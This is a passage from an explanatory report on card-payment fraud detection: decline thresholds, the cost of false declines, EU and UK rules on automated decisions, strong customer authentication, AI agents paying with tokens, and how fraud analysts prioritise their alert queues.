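The issuer's best threshold also depends on whose money is at risk, which the network's dispute rules largely determine. The costs below are assumptions for a $100 purchase.

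| Whose costs count | *L* | *G* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer, which bears the whole loss | $100 | $5 | 4.8% |
| Issuer, which expects to recover half from the merchant | $50 | $5 | 9.1% |
| Issuer, when the merchant bears the loss and the issuer pays $5 to handle the case | $5 | $5 | 50% |
| Issuer, merchant and customer together | $100 | $20 | 16.7% |

An issuer has little financial reason to decline doubtful payments if it can pass the loss to the merchant. If it bears the loss itself, it may decline payments that the merchant and the customer would rather let through, because it doesn't bear the merchant's lost sale or the customer's wasted trip.

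Fraud can also cost more than the stolen amount. *Minimizing the Societal Cost of Credit Card Fraud* (Showalter and Wu, 2019) cites a 2016 LexisNexis survey that put the cost to companies at $2.40 for each dollar of fraud. If that ratio applied to the issuer in the first row, its loss would be $240 and its threshold would be 2.0 percent.

### Why most declines can be mistakes

Consider a million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. A good system catches 700 of the frauds and wrongly stops only 0.3 percent of the genuine payments:

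| | Declined | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Genuine | 2,997 | 996,003 | 999,000 |
| Total | 3,697 | 996,303 | 1,000,000 |

Only 700 of the 3,697 declines (19 percent) are correct. The other 81 percent are false declines. The system wrongly declines only about 0.3 percent of genuine payments, but these mistakes outnumber the frauds it catches because there are 999 genuine payments for every fraud. At this rate, someone who makes 40 card payments a month would have about 1.4 false declines a year, if the mistakes fell evenly on everyone.

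These declines still save money under the earlier assumptions. Stopping 700 frauds at $100 each saves $70,000, and refusing 2,997 good customers at $5 each costs about $15,000. An issuer could raise the threshold to avoid some of these false declines. Suppose the higher threshold caught 500 frauds and wrongly stopped only 0.1 percent of genuine payments, or 999. A third of the declines would be right, but the net saving would fall from $55,000 to $45,000. If a false decline cost $20 instead of $5, however, the higher threshold would save $30,000 and the original one only $10,000. The best threshold therefore depends heavily on the cost of a false decline, which issuers can only estimate.

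The rarity of fraud matters just as much. One of the institutions mentioned earlier had one fraud for every 7,000 genuine payments. At that rate, a million payments would include about 143 frauds, and the same system would catch 100 of them while declining about 3,000 genuine payments. Only about 3 percent of its declines would be correct. At $100 per fraud and $5 per false decline, the system would lose $5,000 more than approving every payment would.

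Showalter and Wu warn that the false-positive rate, the share of genuine payments wrongly flagged, is deceptively low because genuine payments are so numerous. They used a public dataset from a European bank with 492 frauds among 284,807 payments. With a false-positive rate of 1 percent, a system would flag about 2,840 genuine payments in that dataset, or nearly six for each fraud caught, even if it caught every fraud.

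### What false declines cost in practice

Showalter and Wu describe banks and retailers as extremely secretive about fraud, and good measurements of false declines are scarce. The most detailed measurement in this report comes from researchers at MIT and the Spanish bank BBVA. It dates from 2017, so it reflects an older generation of software.

*Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* compared a new model with a bank's system on 1.85 million past payments. When each was set to catch about 89 percent of the frauds, 11.7 percent of the payments flagged by the bank's system were fraudulent, compared with 41 percent for the new model.

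The researchers then estimated the cost to the issuer. They assumed that half of the wrongly blocked purchases would succeed on a second try and that the issuer would lose a 1.75 percent fee on the rest. They counted the full amount of each missed fraud as a loss.

| System | Genuine payments flagged | Cost of these mistakes | Frauds missed | Cost of missed fraud | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
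| BBVA's system | 289,124 | €319,422 | 4,741 | €125,138 | €444,560 |
| New model, ignoring amounts | 53,592 | €39,342 | 5,247 | €638,941 | €678,283 |
| New model, weighted by amount | 133,254 | €183,503 | 4,729 | €71,564 | €255,066 |

At first the new model made far fewer false alarms but cost more overall, because the frauds it missed were larger, averaging €122 compared with €26 for those the bank's system missed. The researchers then multiplied each payment's chance of fraud by its amount and set a new threshold on the result. This made the model the cheapest of the three. Its false alarms more than doubled, but it still made 54 percent fewer than the bank's system.

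That ranking depends on the researchers' low estimate of what a false alarm costs, an average of €1.10 for the bank's system. The estimate excludes the cost of losing customers who switch to another card for good. If each false alarm cost the issuer more than about €7, the version that ignored amounts would be cheaper than the weighted one.

The flag rates don't measure how often BBVA's ordinary customers had payments refused. Every card in the test had suffered at least one fraud, and about 2.3 percent of the payments in that sample were fraudulent, compared with about 0.014 percent in the bank's full set of 900 million payments. Before weighting, the new model wrongly flagged 2.96 percent of genuine payments. If it performed the same across the full set, only about 1 in 245 flagged payments would be fraudulent, although cards with no history of fraud would probably cause fewer false alarms.

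#### The $118 billion estimate

The most quoted estimate of the value of falsely declined purchases in the United States is $118 billion a year, compared with $9 billion of actual card fraud. It comes from a 2015 report by the survey company Javelin Strategy & Research. *Mastercard Introduces AI-Based Fraud Detection Across Its Global Network* (Kern, 2016) reports that Mastercard used the figure to promote its Decision Intelligence service. According to the same Javelin research, about one in six cardholders had a valid payment declined in a year. Of the shoppers affected, 26 percent bought less from the merchant afterward and 32 percent stopped buying there.

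Comparing $118 billion in false declines with $9 billion in fraud is misleading because it sets sales against losses. A shopper whose card fails may pay with another one, and a merchant that loses a sale keeps the goods. If half of the $118 billion went through on a second try, as the MIT and BBVA researchers assumed, issuers would lose about $1 billion in fees at 1.75 percent. Merchants with a 10 percent profit margin would lose about $5.9 billion if the other half of the sales were lost. These sums are large, but they do not make false declines 13 times as costly as fraud.

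More recent industry figures give little indication of how many good customers issuers refuse. Mastercard says users of Decision Intelligence report more than 60 percent fewer false positives on average, but doesn't give the starting rate. PYMNTS's *Nearly 9 in 10 Card Issuers Turn to AI to Stop Fraud* (October 2026) found that 89 percent of issuers planned to adopt or expand at least one AI tool against fraud, but it didn't measure declines.

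### How people control decisions they do not make

Employees decide in advance how the software will treat payments such as the $80 of groceries. They do this in four main ways.

Managers set thresholds by deciding how much fraud to tolerate and how many customers to inconvenience. At Amazon, the business may cap fraud losses or the number of investigations, and either cap can change from month to month. Butler and colleagues' system therefore calculates in advance a range of efficient settings, where the company can reduce one cost only by increasing another. Managers can then check what would happen with more investigators before choosing a setting.

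A fraud team that adds a rule against a new attack also needs to remove it when the attack ends, or the software will keep declining good customers for no benefit. The Mastercard tool allows more than 450 rule changes a week, so people can intervene quickly, but they may have little time to check each change. A single team making 450 changes in a 40-hour week would have just over five minutes for each one, though several teams sharing the work would have longer.

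**Testing models before use.** Engineers can run a new model on past payments or, as Ant International did, let it score live payments without acting on the scores. The MIT and BBVA researchers set the threshold on one group of payments and tested it on another, so they did not judge the model on the data used to tune it. They measured the financial effect as well as accuracy. Showalter and Wu found that the F1 score, a standard measure that combines the share of fraud caught with the share of warnings that are right, did not correlate with cost savings in their experiments.

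**Watching decline rates.** Suppose a faulty rule refuses all 400 payments that an issuer's customers make to a railway company each day. In the earlier example, the issuer's total declines would rise from 3,697 to about 4,100 per million payments, which staff might mistake for a busy day. But the decline rate at the railway company would jump to 100 percent, so staff who check results by merchant, country and card type should find the fault quickly.

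#### What this kind of control misses

These methods reveal patterns, so they work poorly for a single unusual but honest purchase. For example, a customer who rarely spends more than $200 might buy a $2,000 wedding dress while abroad. If the model estimates a 6 percent chance of fraud, well above the threshold, the software declines the payment. Declining all such payments may be the right policy, because 6 out of 100 are fraudulent and the losses would be large, but it is a mistake for this customer. One extra decline will not noticeably change any statistic, and the issuer's staff cannot distinguish it from a blocked theft unless the customer contacts them.

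Unfamiliar circumstances can make a purchase much more likely to be refused. For *Investigation of 3-D Secure's Model for Fraud Detection* (2020), Ali, Groß and van Moorsel made purchases on two websites, varying the amount, the region and the data about the buyer's computer. In the card's home region, fewer than 5 percent of ordinary purchases failed, but 40 percent failed when they changed one factor. In a foreign region, about 60 percent failed, and purchases were almost certain to fail if the amount or the computer data also changed.

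The researchers made these purchases themselves, so the refusals were false declines. The results suggest that false declines are more common for people who travel or change devices, a difference that an average decline rate would hide. They don't show how often ordinary customers are refused, because the purchases were deliberately unusual.

Criminals can also exploit a fixed threshold. Butler and colleagues observe that fraudulent orders tend to cluster just below the threshold for investigation, much as thieves once kept their purchases below the floor limit. Their system therefore gives orders near the threshold more weight when it learns from new cases. Staff who review only declined payments would miss these frauds because the software approved them.

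### What the law requires when no person reviews a decline

The EU has the most developed rules on automated decisions. They may entitle a cardholder to have a person reconsider a declined payment, but they do not require a person to approve each payment beforehand.

#### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorizes it, or when the person has given explicit consent.

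Whether a declined card payment is significant enough probably depends on the circumstances. A shopper who pays for groceries with another card is only slightly inconvenienced, but a traveler whose only card stops working abroad may be unable to pay for a hotel. Recital 71, an explanatory passage in the GDPR, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a covered decision but does not mention declined purchases.

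Even if Article 22 applies, an issuer can point to its exceptions. It could argue that automatic decisions are necessary for the card contract, since nobody could investigate a payment within Visa's limit of ten seconds or less. Recital 71 also says the law may authorize automated decisions for monitoring and preventing fraud.

An issuer relying on the contract or on consent must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automated decisions must also provide suitable safeguards. These safeguards can all apply after the decline. The GDPR generally gives an organization a month to respond to such a request. That may help a customer whose card remains blocked, but it is too late for someone trying to pay for groceries.

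#### Scores supplied by another company

Card networks often calculate the fraud score, while the issuer makes the final decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a similar division of work in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit information agency. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and broadly how it calculated scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret and said its clients made the actual decisions.

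In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit agency's production of a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the customer could be left without an explanation, because the agency would not owe one and the bank would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

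The ruling concerned credit scores, so its application to card fraud is uncertain. If an issuer declined almost every payment above a certain network score, the network would be in a position much like SCHUFA's. The comparison is weaker if the issuer combines the score with its own model and rules and the account's history. A court would also have to find that declining a payment significantly affects the cardholder, which is easier to show for a refused loan.

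#### Proposed changes to Article 22

Article 22 remains in force in the EU, but lawmakers are considering changes to the GDPR that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted that a draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure.

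The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks between the institutions could begin once the European Parliament had agreed its own position. The proposed changes were therefore not yet law.

#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight, but makes an exception for systems used to detect financial fraud. A model that only estimates whether a thief is using a card should fall within that exception, but one that also estimates whether the cardholder can repay may not. Issuers still have duties under the GDPR even when the exception applies.

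On May 7, 2026, the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on amendments to this law, including rules on using sensitive personal data to detect bias, according to Digital Policy Alert.

#### The United Kingdom and the United States

EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that the UK has replaced its version of Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, confirms in *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* that the new data protection provisions are in force. UK law now generally permits significant automated decisions, with tighter limits when they rely on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The organization must tell the person about the decision, let them challenge it, and provide human intervention on request. Here too, a declined cardholder has to show that the decision was significant.

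The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. Its Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in credit, including credit cards, and requires lenders to explain many refusals. Regulation B, which implements the act, has long exempted lenders from explaining most refusals to authorize a purchase at the point of sale. But a bank that closes a customer's account because it suspects fraud may have to give reasons.

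## Asking the cardholder to confirm

A cardholder usually knows at once whether a payment is genuine, while an employee of the issuer would have to check records or telephone the cardholder. Issuers therefore often ask the cardholder to confirm through a banking app, a code or a PIN. European law requires this for many payments, and cardholders in Europe confirmed about 44 billion card payments in 2024. The method can fail if a criminal tricks the cardholder into confirming. It also has to change when an AI agent does the buying, because the cardholder may not be present to confirm the payment.

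Asking cardholders to confirm payments also divides among them work that would otherwise need 1.3 million full-time reviewers on Visa's network. If each check takes 30 seconds, a cardholder who makes 40 payments a month could check them all in 20 minutes, and the issuer would pay no wages for that time.

### How an issuer asks

#### Before an online payment

3-D Secure is a system that lets an issuer check an online buyer's identity before authorization begins. The "3-D" stands for three domains: the issuer's systems, the acquirer's, and the network's systems that connect them. If the shopper orders the $80 of groceries online, it works as follows:

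1. The shopper enters the card details, and the merchant's software sends the issuer an authentication request describing the purchase.
2. The issuer's software approves the request without a challenge, refuses it, or challenges the cardholder.
3. If there is a challenge, the shopper confirms the purchase in the banking app or types in a code from a text message.
4. The issuer sends back a coded proof of the result.
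5. The merchant attaches the proof to an ordinary authorization request. The issuer can still decline the payment, for example because too little credit remains.

The challenge happens before the authorization request, so the issuer's limit of ten seconds or less does not apply to it.

A business that issues cards through Stripe can itself make the choice in step 2, for example by challenging every purchase above a certain amount. Stripe gives the business three seconds to reply and challenges the cardholder if the reply is late or invalid (*Issuing real-time authentications*).

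#### Between two attempts

An issuer can also ask the cardholder to confirm after the authorization request arrives, by declining the payment and inviting them to try again. In Stripe's version, the business declines the request within the usual two seconds and has Stripe text the cardholder. If the cardholder confirms the purchase, a second attempt can go through. The cardholder can take several minutes between the two requests.

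Asking the cardholder to confirm works well in a shop, where the buyer can tap again. It works less well for an online order if the buyer has already left the page, or for a ticket that somebody else may buy in the meantime.

#### At the till

A shopper enters a PIN or unlocks a phone with a fingerprint before the terminal sends the request. This takes only a few seconds, but it mainly shows who is paying, since a shopper can unlock a phone without checking the amount on the terminal.

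The times below are rough estimates for a cardholder with a phone at hand.

| Method | When the cardholder acts | Time the cardholder needs |
|---|---|---|
| Phone unlock | Before the request | 1 to 3 seconds |
| PIN | Before the request | 2 to 5 seconds |
| 3-D Secure, confirmation in an app | Before the request | 10 to 30 seconds |
| 3-D Secure, code by text message | Before the request | 20 to 60 seconds |
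| Decline, text message and second attempt | Between two requests | 30 seconds to several minutes |

### When a challenge is worthwhile

Some genuine buyers abandon a challenge because the code doesn't arrive, the app needs an update or they lose patience. The share varies with the method, the shop and the buyer. Official fraud statistics don't include it because they count payments, not abandoned purchases. An issuer can still calculate how many lost buyers it can tolerate.

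Let *a* be the share of genuine buyers who give up and *b* the share of frauds that pass the challenge. As before, *p* is the chance of fraud, *L* the loss from approving a fraud and *G* the cost of losing a genuine payment. A challenge has an expected cost of

*p* × *b* × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *a* × *G*

The issuer should challenge the cardholder when doing so costs less than both approving, *p* × *L*, and declining, (1 − *p*) × *G*. The table uses the earlier costs of $100 for a fraud and $5 for a lost genuine payment. Without challenges, these costs put the decline threshold at 4.8 percent.

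| Genuine buyers who give up | Frauds that pass | Approve below | Challenge between | Decline above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.6% | 0.6% and 31% | 31% |
| 30% | 10% | 1.6% | 1.6% and 26% | 26% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.0% | 1.0% and 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 30% | 50% | 2.9% | 2.9% and 6.5% | 6.5% |

Even a poor challenge can be useful unless genuine buyers fail it as often as criminals do, in which case the two thresholds meet at 4.8 percent.

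A challenge particularly helps customers making unusual but legitimate purchases. A customer buying a wedding dress abroad, for example, can confirm the purchase and leave with the dress.

### Strong customer authentication in Europe

The EU's rule on strong customer authentication limits issuers' choice by requiring payers to confirm many electronic payments with at least two of three kinds of evidence: something only the payer knows, such as a PIN; something the payer has, such as a card or phone; and a personal trait, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, the authentication code must also be specific to the amount and the payee, so a criminal who steals the code for an €80 grocery order can't use it to buy an €800 phone elsewhere.

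Cardholders made about 111 billion payments in 2024 with cards issued in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). According to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, they completed strong authentication for 40 percent of electronic card payments by number and 64 percent by value. The share by number is lower mainly because people often tap a card for small purchases without entering a PIN.

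The rule exempts contactless payments of up to €50, but the issuer must require authentication again after a certain number of taps or a certain total amount, so cardholders sometimes have to enter a PIN for a small purchase. Other exemptions cover transport fares, regular payments of the same amount and payments to merchants that the cardholder has listed as trusted.

#### The exemption for low-risk payments

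A payment provider, such as an issuer or acquirer, may also skip authentication for an online payment that its software judges to be low-risk. The software looks for warning signs such as unusual spending or an abnormal location. The provider must also keep its own fraud rate low. Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which contains the detailed rules, sets these limits for card payments:

| Size of payment | Highest fraud rate the provider may have | Fraud per €100 spent |
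|---|---|---|
| Up to €100 | 0.13% | 13 cents |
| Up to €250 | 0.06% | 6 cents |
| Up to €500 | 0.01% | 1 cent |
| Over €500 | No exemption | – |

The fraud rate covers all the provider's remote card payments over 90 days, including authenticated ones. A provider with a rate of 0.08 percent may skip the challenge for a low-risk €80 grocery order but not for a €200 coat. In 2024 the average rate for remote payments with EEA cards was 0.091 percent, so a provider with that rate would be able to skip the challenge only for low-risk payments up to €100.

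These limits give providers a reason to detect fraud well, because those that keep fraud low can interrupt fewer customers. As a result, the same €200 purchase may require a challenge with one provider but not with another.

### Fraud with and without authentication

The EBA and ECB report that within the EEA, the 2024 fraud rate for card payments without strong authentication was twice the rate for payments with it, by both value and number. When the merchant's provider was outside the EEA, where strong authentication may not be required, the rate without it was three times as high by value and four times by number.

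Providers chose which of these payments to authenticate partly according to risk, so the difference between the two groups does not measure how much fraud authentication prevents. This selection can even make authentication appear to increase fraud. For example, if an issuer authenticates only risky payments, and doing so halves their fraud rate from 20 to 10 in 10,000, they will still have ten times the fraud rate of safe payments with a rate of 1 in 10,000.

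Something similar seems to happen with bank transfers. Transfers with strong authentication had a higher fraud rate than exempt ones, and the EBA and ECB explain that providers usually authenticate the larger or riskier transfers. Many exempt transfers are also unattractive to criminals, such as those between one person's own accounts.

With cards, the mix of payments could bias the comparison in either direction. Payments without authentication include billions of small taps in shops, which have very little fraud and make the group look safer. They also include online payments that have much more fraud. The table lists the three most common reasons for not authenticating remote card payments.

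| Reason for no authentication | Share of such payments, 2024 | Fraud rate by value, second half of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Provider judged the payment low-risk | 29% | 0.08% |
| Provider reported it as outside the rule | 26% | 0.16% |
| Merchant started the payment under an earlier agreement | 22% | 0.12% |

Payments that providers judged low-risk had almost as much fraud per euro as remote card payments in general. The risk checks may still have worked, since authentication protected many of the other payments. The high number of payments reported as outside the rule is more troubling, and the EBA and ECB say that whether providers are applying the rule correctly should be investigated.

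Fraud was also about 17 times higher on card payments to recipients outside the EEA than on domestic ones. The EBA (2025) presents this as evidence that authentication works. Authentication probably explains part of the difference, but criminals can choose where to use stolen card details, and cross-border purchases differ from domestic ones in other ways. A provider could measure the effect of authentication more clearly by challenging a random sample of the payments it would normally exempt and comparing fraud rates between the sample and the rest.

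### When the cardholder's answer does not help

#### Deception

Authentication shows that the cardholder took part in a payment, but a criminal may have persuaded them to do so. A caller might claim to be from the bank's fraud department and ask the cardholder to "cancel" a suspicious purchase by pressing the button that approves it. If the app displays the merchant and amount, the cardholder may notice the deception, though the caller may have prepared an explanation.

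Such cases are still a small part of card fraud. Manipulation of payers rose from 6 percent of the value of fraud on EEA cards in early 2022 to 9 percent in late 2024. For bank transfers, where strong authentication is more common, the share reached 74 percent in 2024. Criminals may turn to deception when they cannot get past authentication, so the share for cards could rise as authentication spreads.

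#### Too many prompts

About one in 6,500 payments with EEA cards was fraudulent in 2024. At that rate, a cardholder who made 40 payments a month and had to confirm each one would go more than 13 years, on average, before the first fraud, and by then would probably be pressing "yes" out of habit.

Asking less often makes each prompt more informative. If an issuer asked only about the most suspicious 1 percent of payments, and these contained half of all frauds, the same cardholder would get about five prompts a year, and about one in 130 would concern a fraud. Fraud would still be rare among the prompts, but an unexpected question is more likely to get the cardholder's attention than a daily one.

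#### No answer

A cardholder may have no signal, a dead battery or a foreign SIM card that cannot receive the bank's texts. A thief who steals a bag may get both the card and the phone. The issuer must then approve or decline the payment without the cardholder's answer, and a decline causes the most trouble for people who don't own a smartphone or are traveling.

Cardholders don't always notice messages from the bank. *Detection and Impact of Debit/Credit Card Fraud* (Alashwali, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 150 American victims of card fraud. Victims who learned of the fraud from a notification tended to detect it sooner, but more victims discovered it by looking through their statements. The survey covered only victims, so it doesn't measure how many frauds other cardholders stopped by answering a message, but it suggests that an issuer should not count on a quick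 reply.

### When an AI agent makes the purchase

An AI agent can find, choose and pay for a product on the cardholder's behalf. The cardholder might ask it on Monday to buy running shoes if the price falls below $100, and the agent might do so at 3 a.m. on Thursday. Nobody is present at that hour to answer a challenge, and if the agent waits until morning, it might miss the offer.

Agents can also look like criminals to fraud software. Forestell (2025), Visa's product chief, writes in *From bot to buyer* that agent purchases often match the patterns that older fraud systems block. For example, an agent may fill in a checkout page in a second from a computer in a data center, much as a criminal's program would.

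#### Recording permission in advance

The main networks both deal with this by giving the agent its own token. Eco's *What Is Mastercard Agent Pay?*, a guide from a payments technology vendor, dates Mastercard's program to April 2025 and says its tokens tie a card to a particular agent, a range of merchants and the cardholder's terms. According to Eco, a purchase works like this:

1. The cardholder registers the agent with the issuer and sets limits, such as the most it may spend in a session, which merchants it may use and how long the permission lasts.
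2. The issuer requests a token with those limits from Mastercard, which delivers it to the agent.
3. The agent presents the token at checkout in place of a card number.
4. Mastercard checks that the payment is within the limits as part of the authorization.

The cardholder becomes more like the issuer's staff, who write rules for software to apply later. Software can easily enforce a $100 limit on the running shoes, but it can't tell from the payment whether the agent bought the wrong size. A per-session limit also doesn't cap total spending, so an agent allowed to spend $100 a session could spend $1,000 in ten sessions.

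Sataua (2026) reports in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* that Mastercard introduced a virtual card in September 2026 that an AI agent can use without asking the cardholder before each purchase. Cardholders can restrict the amount and the retailers, or require the agent to ask before it pays. Requiring the agent to ask restores the ordinary challenge, along with the problem of too many prompts.

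Mastercard keeps a fuller record through Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google and announced in Fourez (2026), *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*. According to The Paypers' *[MPE 2026] Strategic talks*, the record contains the consumer's identity, instructions, limits and consent, and the agent's actions. Cryptography protects it against tampering, and those involved in a later dispute can see the parts they need.

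Visa Intelligent Commerce likewise uses agent-specific payment tokens. In October 2025 Visa added the Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with the internet company Cloudflare, to help merchants distinguish genuine agents from malicious programs. The agent signs its requests cryptographically, and the merchant can still identify the consumer behind it. The signature identifies the agent but doesn't prevent it from misinterpreting its instructions.

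In Europe, strong customer authentication also applies to agent purchases. Visa says European issuers have completed live agent purchases and authenticated them with its Payment Passkeys. A passkey is a digital key that a person unlocks on a device, for example with a fingerprint.

#### What the issuer sees

With an agent's token, the issuer can know that an agent is paying and that the payment is within the limits, but it may not know what the cardholder asked for. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), on a banking conference that November, describes this as a central difficulty. A bank might see $95 spent at a shoe shop and have no reason to object, even though the cardholder asked for children's shoes and the agent bought hiking boots.

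The issuer knows even less if the cardholder gives the agent an ordinary card number. JPMorgan Chase has begun blocking such purchases, while agents are already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Stripe avoids the problem by giving the agent a one-time virtual card, but merchants complain that it counts as a commercial card and costs more to accept. Mastercard would prefer agents to use tokens for consumers' existing cards, as PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports.

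#### Use and disputes so far

Mastercard told The Paypers that by 2026, 99 percent of issuers could support its agent tokens, but it described actual use as first transactions and pilots. Visa reported in 2025 that AI-driven traffic to American retail websites had grown by more than 4,700 percent in a year. That figure includes agents that only browse, so it is a poor measure of how many pay.

Many shoppers still want to approve purchases themselves. Sataua reports that in a survey for the payments company ACI Worldwide, only 7 percent of British and American fashion shoppers would let an AI assistant buy under conditions set in advance without their approval. Meta's shopping agent, Muse, finds products and goes through checkout but leaves final approval to the user.

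It is also unclear who pays when an agent gets a purchase wrong. Mastercard told Sataua that Verifiable Intent could help settle disputes, but did not say who would be responsible if an agent exceeded its instructions. The record could show that the cardholder asked for children's shoes, but someone must still decide whether the merchant, the issuer, the cardholder or the agent's developer pays for the boots the agent bought. At the November conference, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. PYMNTS reports that, for now, the cardholder's grounds for disputing the purchase depend partly on whether the agent used a credit card or a debit card.

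## What fraud analysts do after a payment is approved

Fraud analysts usually examine a card payment after the issuer has approved it. They can no longer stop that payment, but they can block the card before a thief uses it again. A team can check only a tiny share of payments, so its results depend heavily on how well software chooses which ones to check. In one large test, improving how the software learned from analysts' verdicts raised the number of fraudulent cards found from 25 to 37 in every 100 checked. Online merchants can also review an order before shipping it, although software is taking over some of that work.

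### The alert queue

Suppose a thief pays for $80 of groceries with a stolen card and the issuer's software approves the payment. An analyst will see it only if software ranks it among the most suspicious payments of the day. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe the process, based on the system of a company that worked with them:

1. Simple rules block requests that are clearly fraudulent. The rest go through if they pass the ordinary checks on the card and account.
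2. Software compares each approved payment with the card's history and gives it a fraud score.
3. The riskiest payments appear on the analyst's screen as alerts, together with their scores.
4. The analyst calls the cardholder and checks the card's recent payments.
5. If the cardholder did not make them, the analyst blocks the card immediately. Otherwise the analyst clears the alert.
6. The analyst records each payment as genuine or fraudulent. The software learns from these verdicts when it retrains, usually at the end of the day.

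In this system the detailed scoring happens only after approval. Issuers that score payments during authorization can send the doubtful ones they approve to the same kind of queue. They can also text cardholders first, so that analysts call only those who don't reply.

The queue is short compared with the number of payments. One dataset in the 2017 study contained 54.8 million online payments over 296 days, or about 185,000 a day, of which roughly 440 were fraudulent. The researchers assumed that analysts could check 100 cards a day.

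Public figures on how long each check takes are scarce. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant bank payments, assumes a median of six minutes per case because it has no public source for the real figure. Its standard team has six analysts, and the alerts would keep five of them fully busy. With only three analysts, at least two-fifths of the alerts would go unexamined, however well the analysts worked.

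False alarms use up analysts' limited time. Analysts who receive too many may also start ignoring new alerts, as Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues warn in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (2015).

### Judging the top of the list

For analysts, card precision, the share of checked cards that turn out to be fraudulent, is a more useful measure of a fraud model than the AUC. Researchers often use the AUC to judge how well a model ranks all payments. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen fraud a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine payment. Improving the order of low-scoring payments can raise the AUC, but it doesn't help an analyst who can check only the 100 highest-scoring cards.

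The two measures can favor different models. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues compared five ways of training a model on the larger dataset:

| What the model learned from | AUC | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked |
|---|---|---|
| All payments from the past week, correctly labeled (impossible in practice) | 0.96 | 30 |
| Analysts' recent verdicts only | 0.87 | 32 |
| Older payments only | 0.94 | 25 |
| Recent verdicts and older payments mixed together | 0.91 | 25 |
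| Separate models for verdicts and older payments, with their scores averaged | 0.94 | 37 |

The model trained only on analysts' verdicts was the worst at ranking payments overall, yet it found more fraudulent cards than the model with the best overall ranking. It had learned to separate fraud from suspicious-looking genuine payments, which is what matters at the top of the list.

Card precision is the share of checked cards that turn out to be fraudulent, so if only 50 cards are fraudulent on a given day, analysts who check 100 can't do better than 50 percent. Finding 40 of them would be a precision of 40 percent, but 80 percent of the best possible result. The measure also counts a $10 fraud the same as a $1,000 one. An issuer that wants to prevent losses might check a card with a 40 percent chance of fraud and $2,000 of unused credit before one with a 60 percent chance and only $100 left.

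Hiring more analysts uncovers more fraud, but each additional check is less likely to find any. On the smaller dataset, the best model achieved 40 percent of the highest possible card precision when analysts checked 100 cards a day, and 48 percent when they checked 300. At those rates, on a day with 150 fraudulent cards, analysts would find 40 with 100 checks and 72 with 300. They would find only 32 more cards in the additional 200 checks, or about one in every six checked.

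### Learning from analysts' verdicts

Analysts' verdicts arrive quickly but cover few payments. Information about the others comes later, when cardholders report fraud. If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, the system treats it as genuine. If a cardholder never notices a fraud, the model is therefore trained to treat similar payments as safe.

If engineers put all this information into one training set, the many older payments outweigh the few recent verdicts. Training two models and averaging their scores gives the verdicts more influence. This change raised the number of fraudulent cards found per 100 checked from 25 to 37 with no extra calls, and from 22 to 35 on the smaller dataset.

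Recent verdicts also help when fraud changes. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues joined payments from nonconsecutive months to create sudden changes. Card precision fell by 7.7 percent for the combined system and by 12.5 percent for a model trained only on older payments.

#### Random checks

Analysts mostly review payments that the model has already flagged, so their verdicts reveal little about the fraud it misses. An issuer could learn more by having analysts check a random sample of payments, but few of those would be fraudulent.

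Researchers disagree about whether issuers have analysts check random payments. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues say analysts would ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine, because they need to concentrate on the riskiest ones. Shuster, Zloof and colleagues (2025), in *FIA Framework*, say real systems routinely include random payments to find new kinds of fraud.

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) examines how much random checking an organization needs before it lets software act alone. It proposes letting software approve or block payments in a range of scores only if random checks find few enough mistakes in that range. Analysts decide on all other payments.

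Deng tested the method with simulated checks on three sets of financial transactions. On one set, software could handle 84.4 percent of cases, leaving 15.6 percent for analysts. Having to check some of the automated cases as well raised the analysts' total workload to 24.1 percent. Across the three sets, the workload ranged from 24.1 to 46 percent. Too few random checks delayed automation, and too many used up the time it was supposed to save.

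These results assume that the risk has not changed since the checks. Deng proves that some assumption about change is unavoidable. Until verdicts on today's payments arrive, the records are consistent with every payment today being genuine or every one being fraudulent.

### The time before a stolen card is blocked

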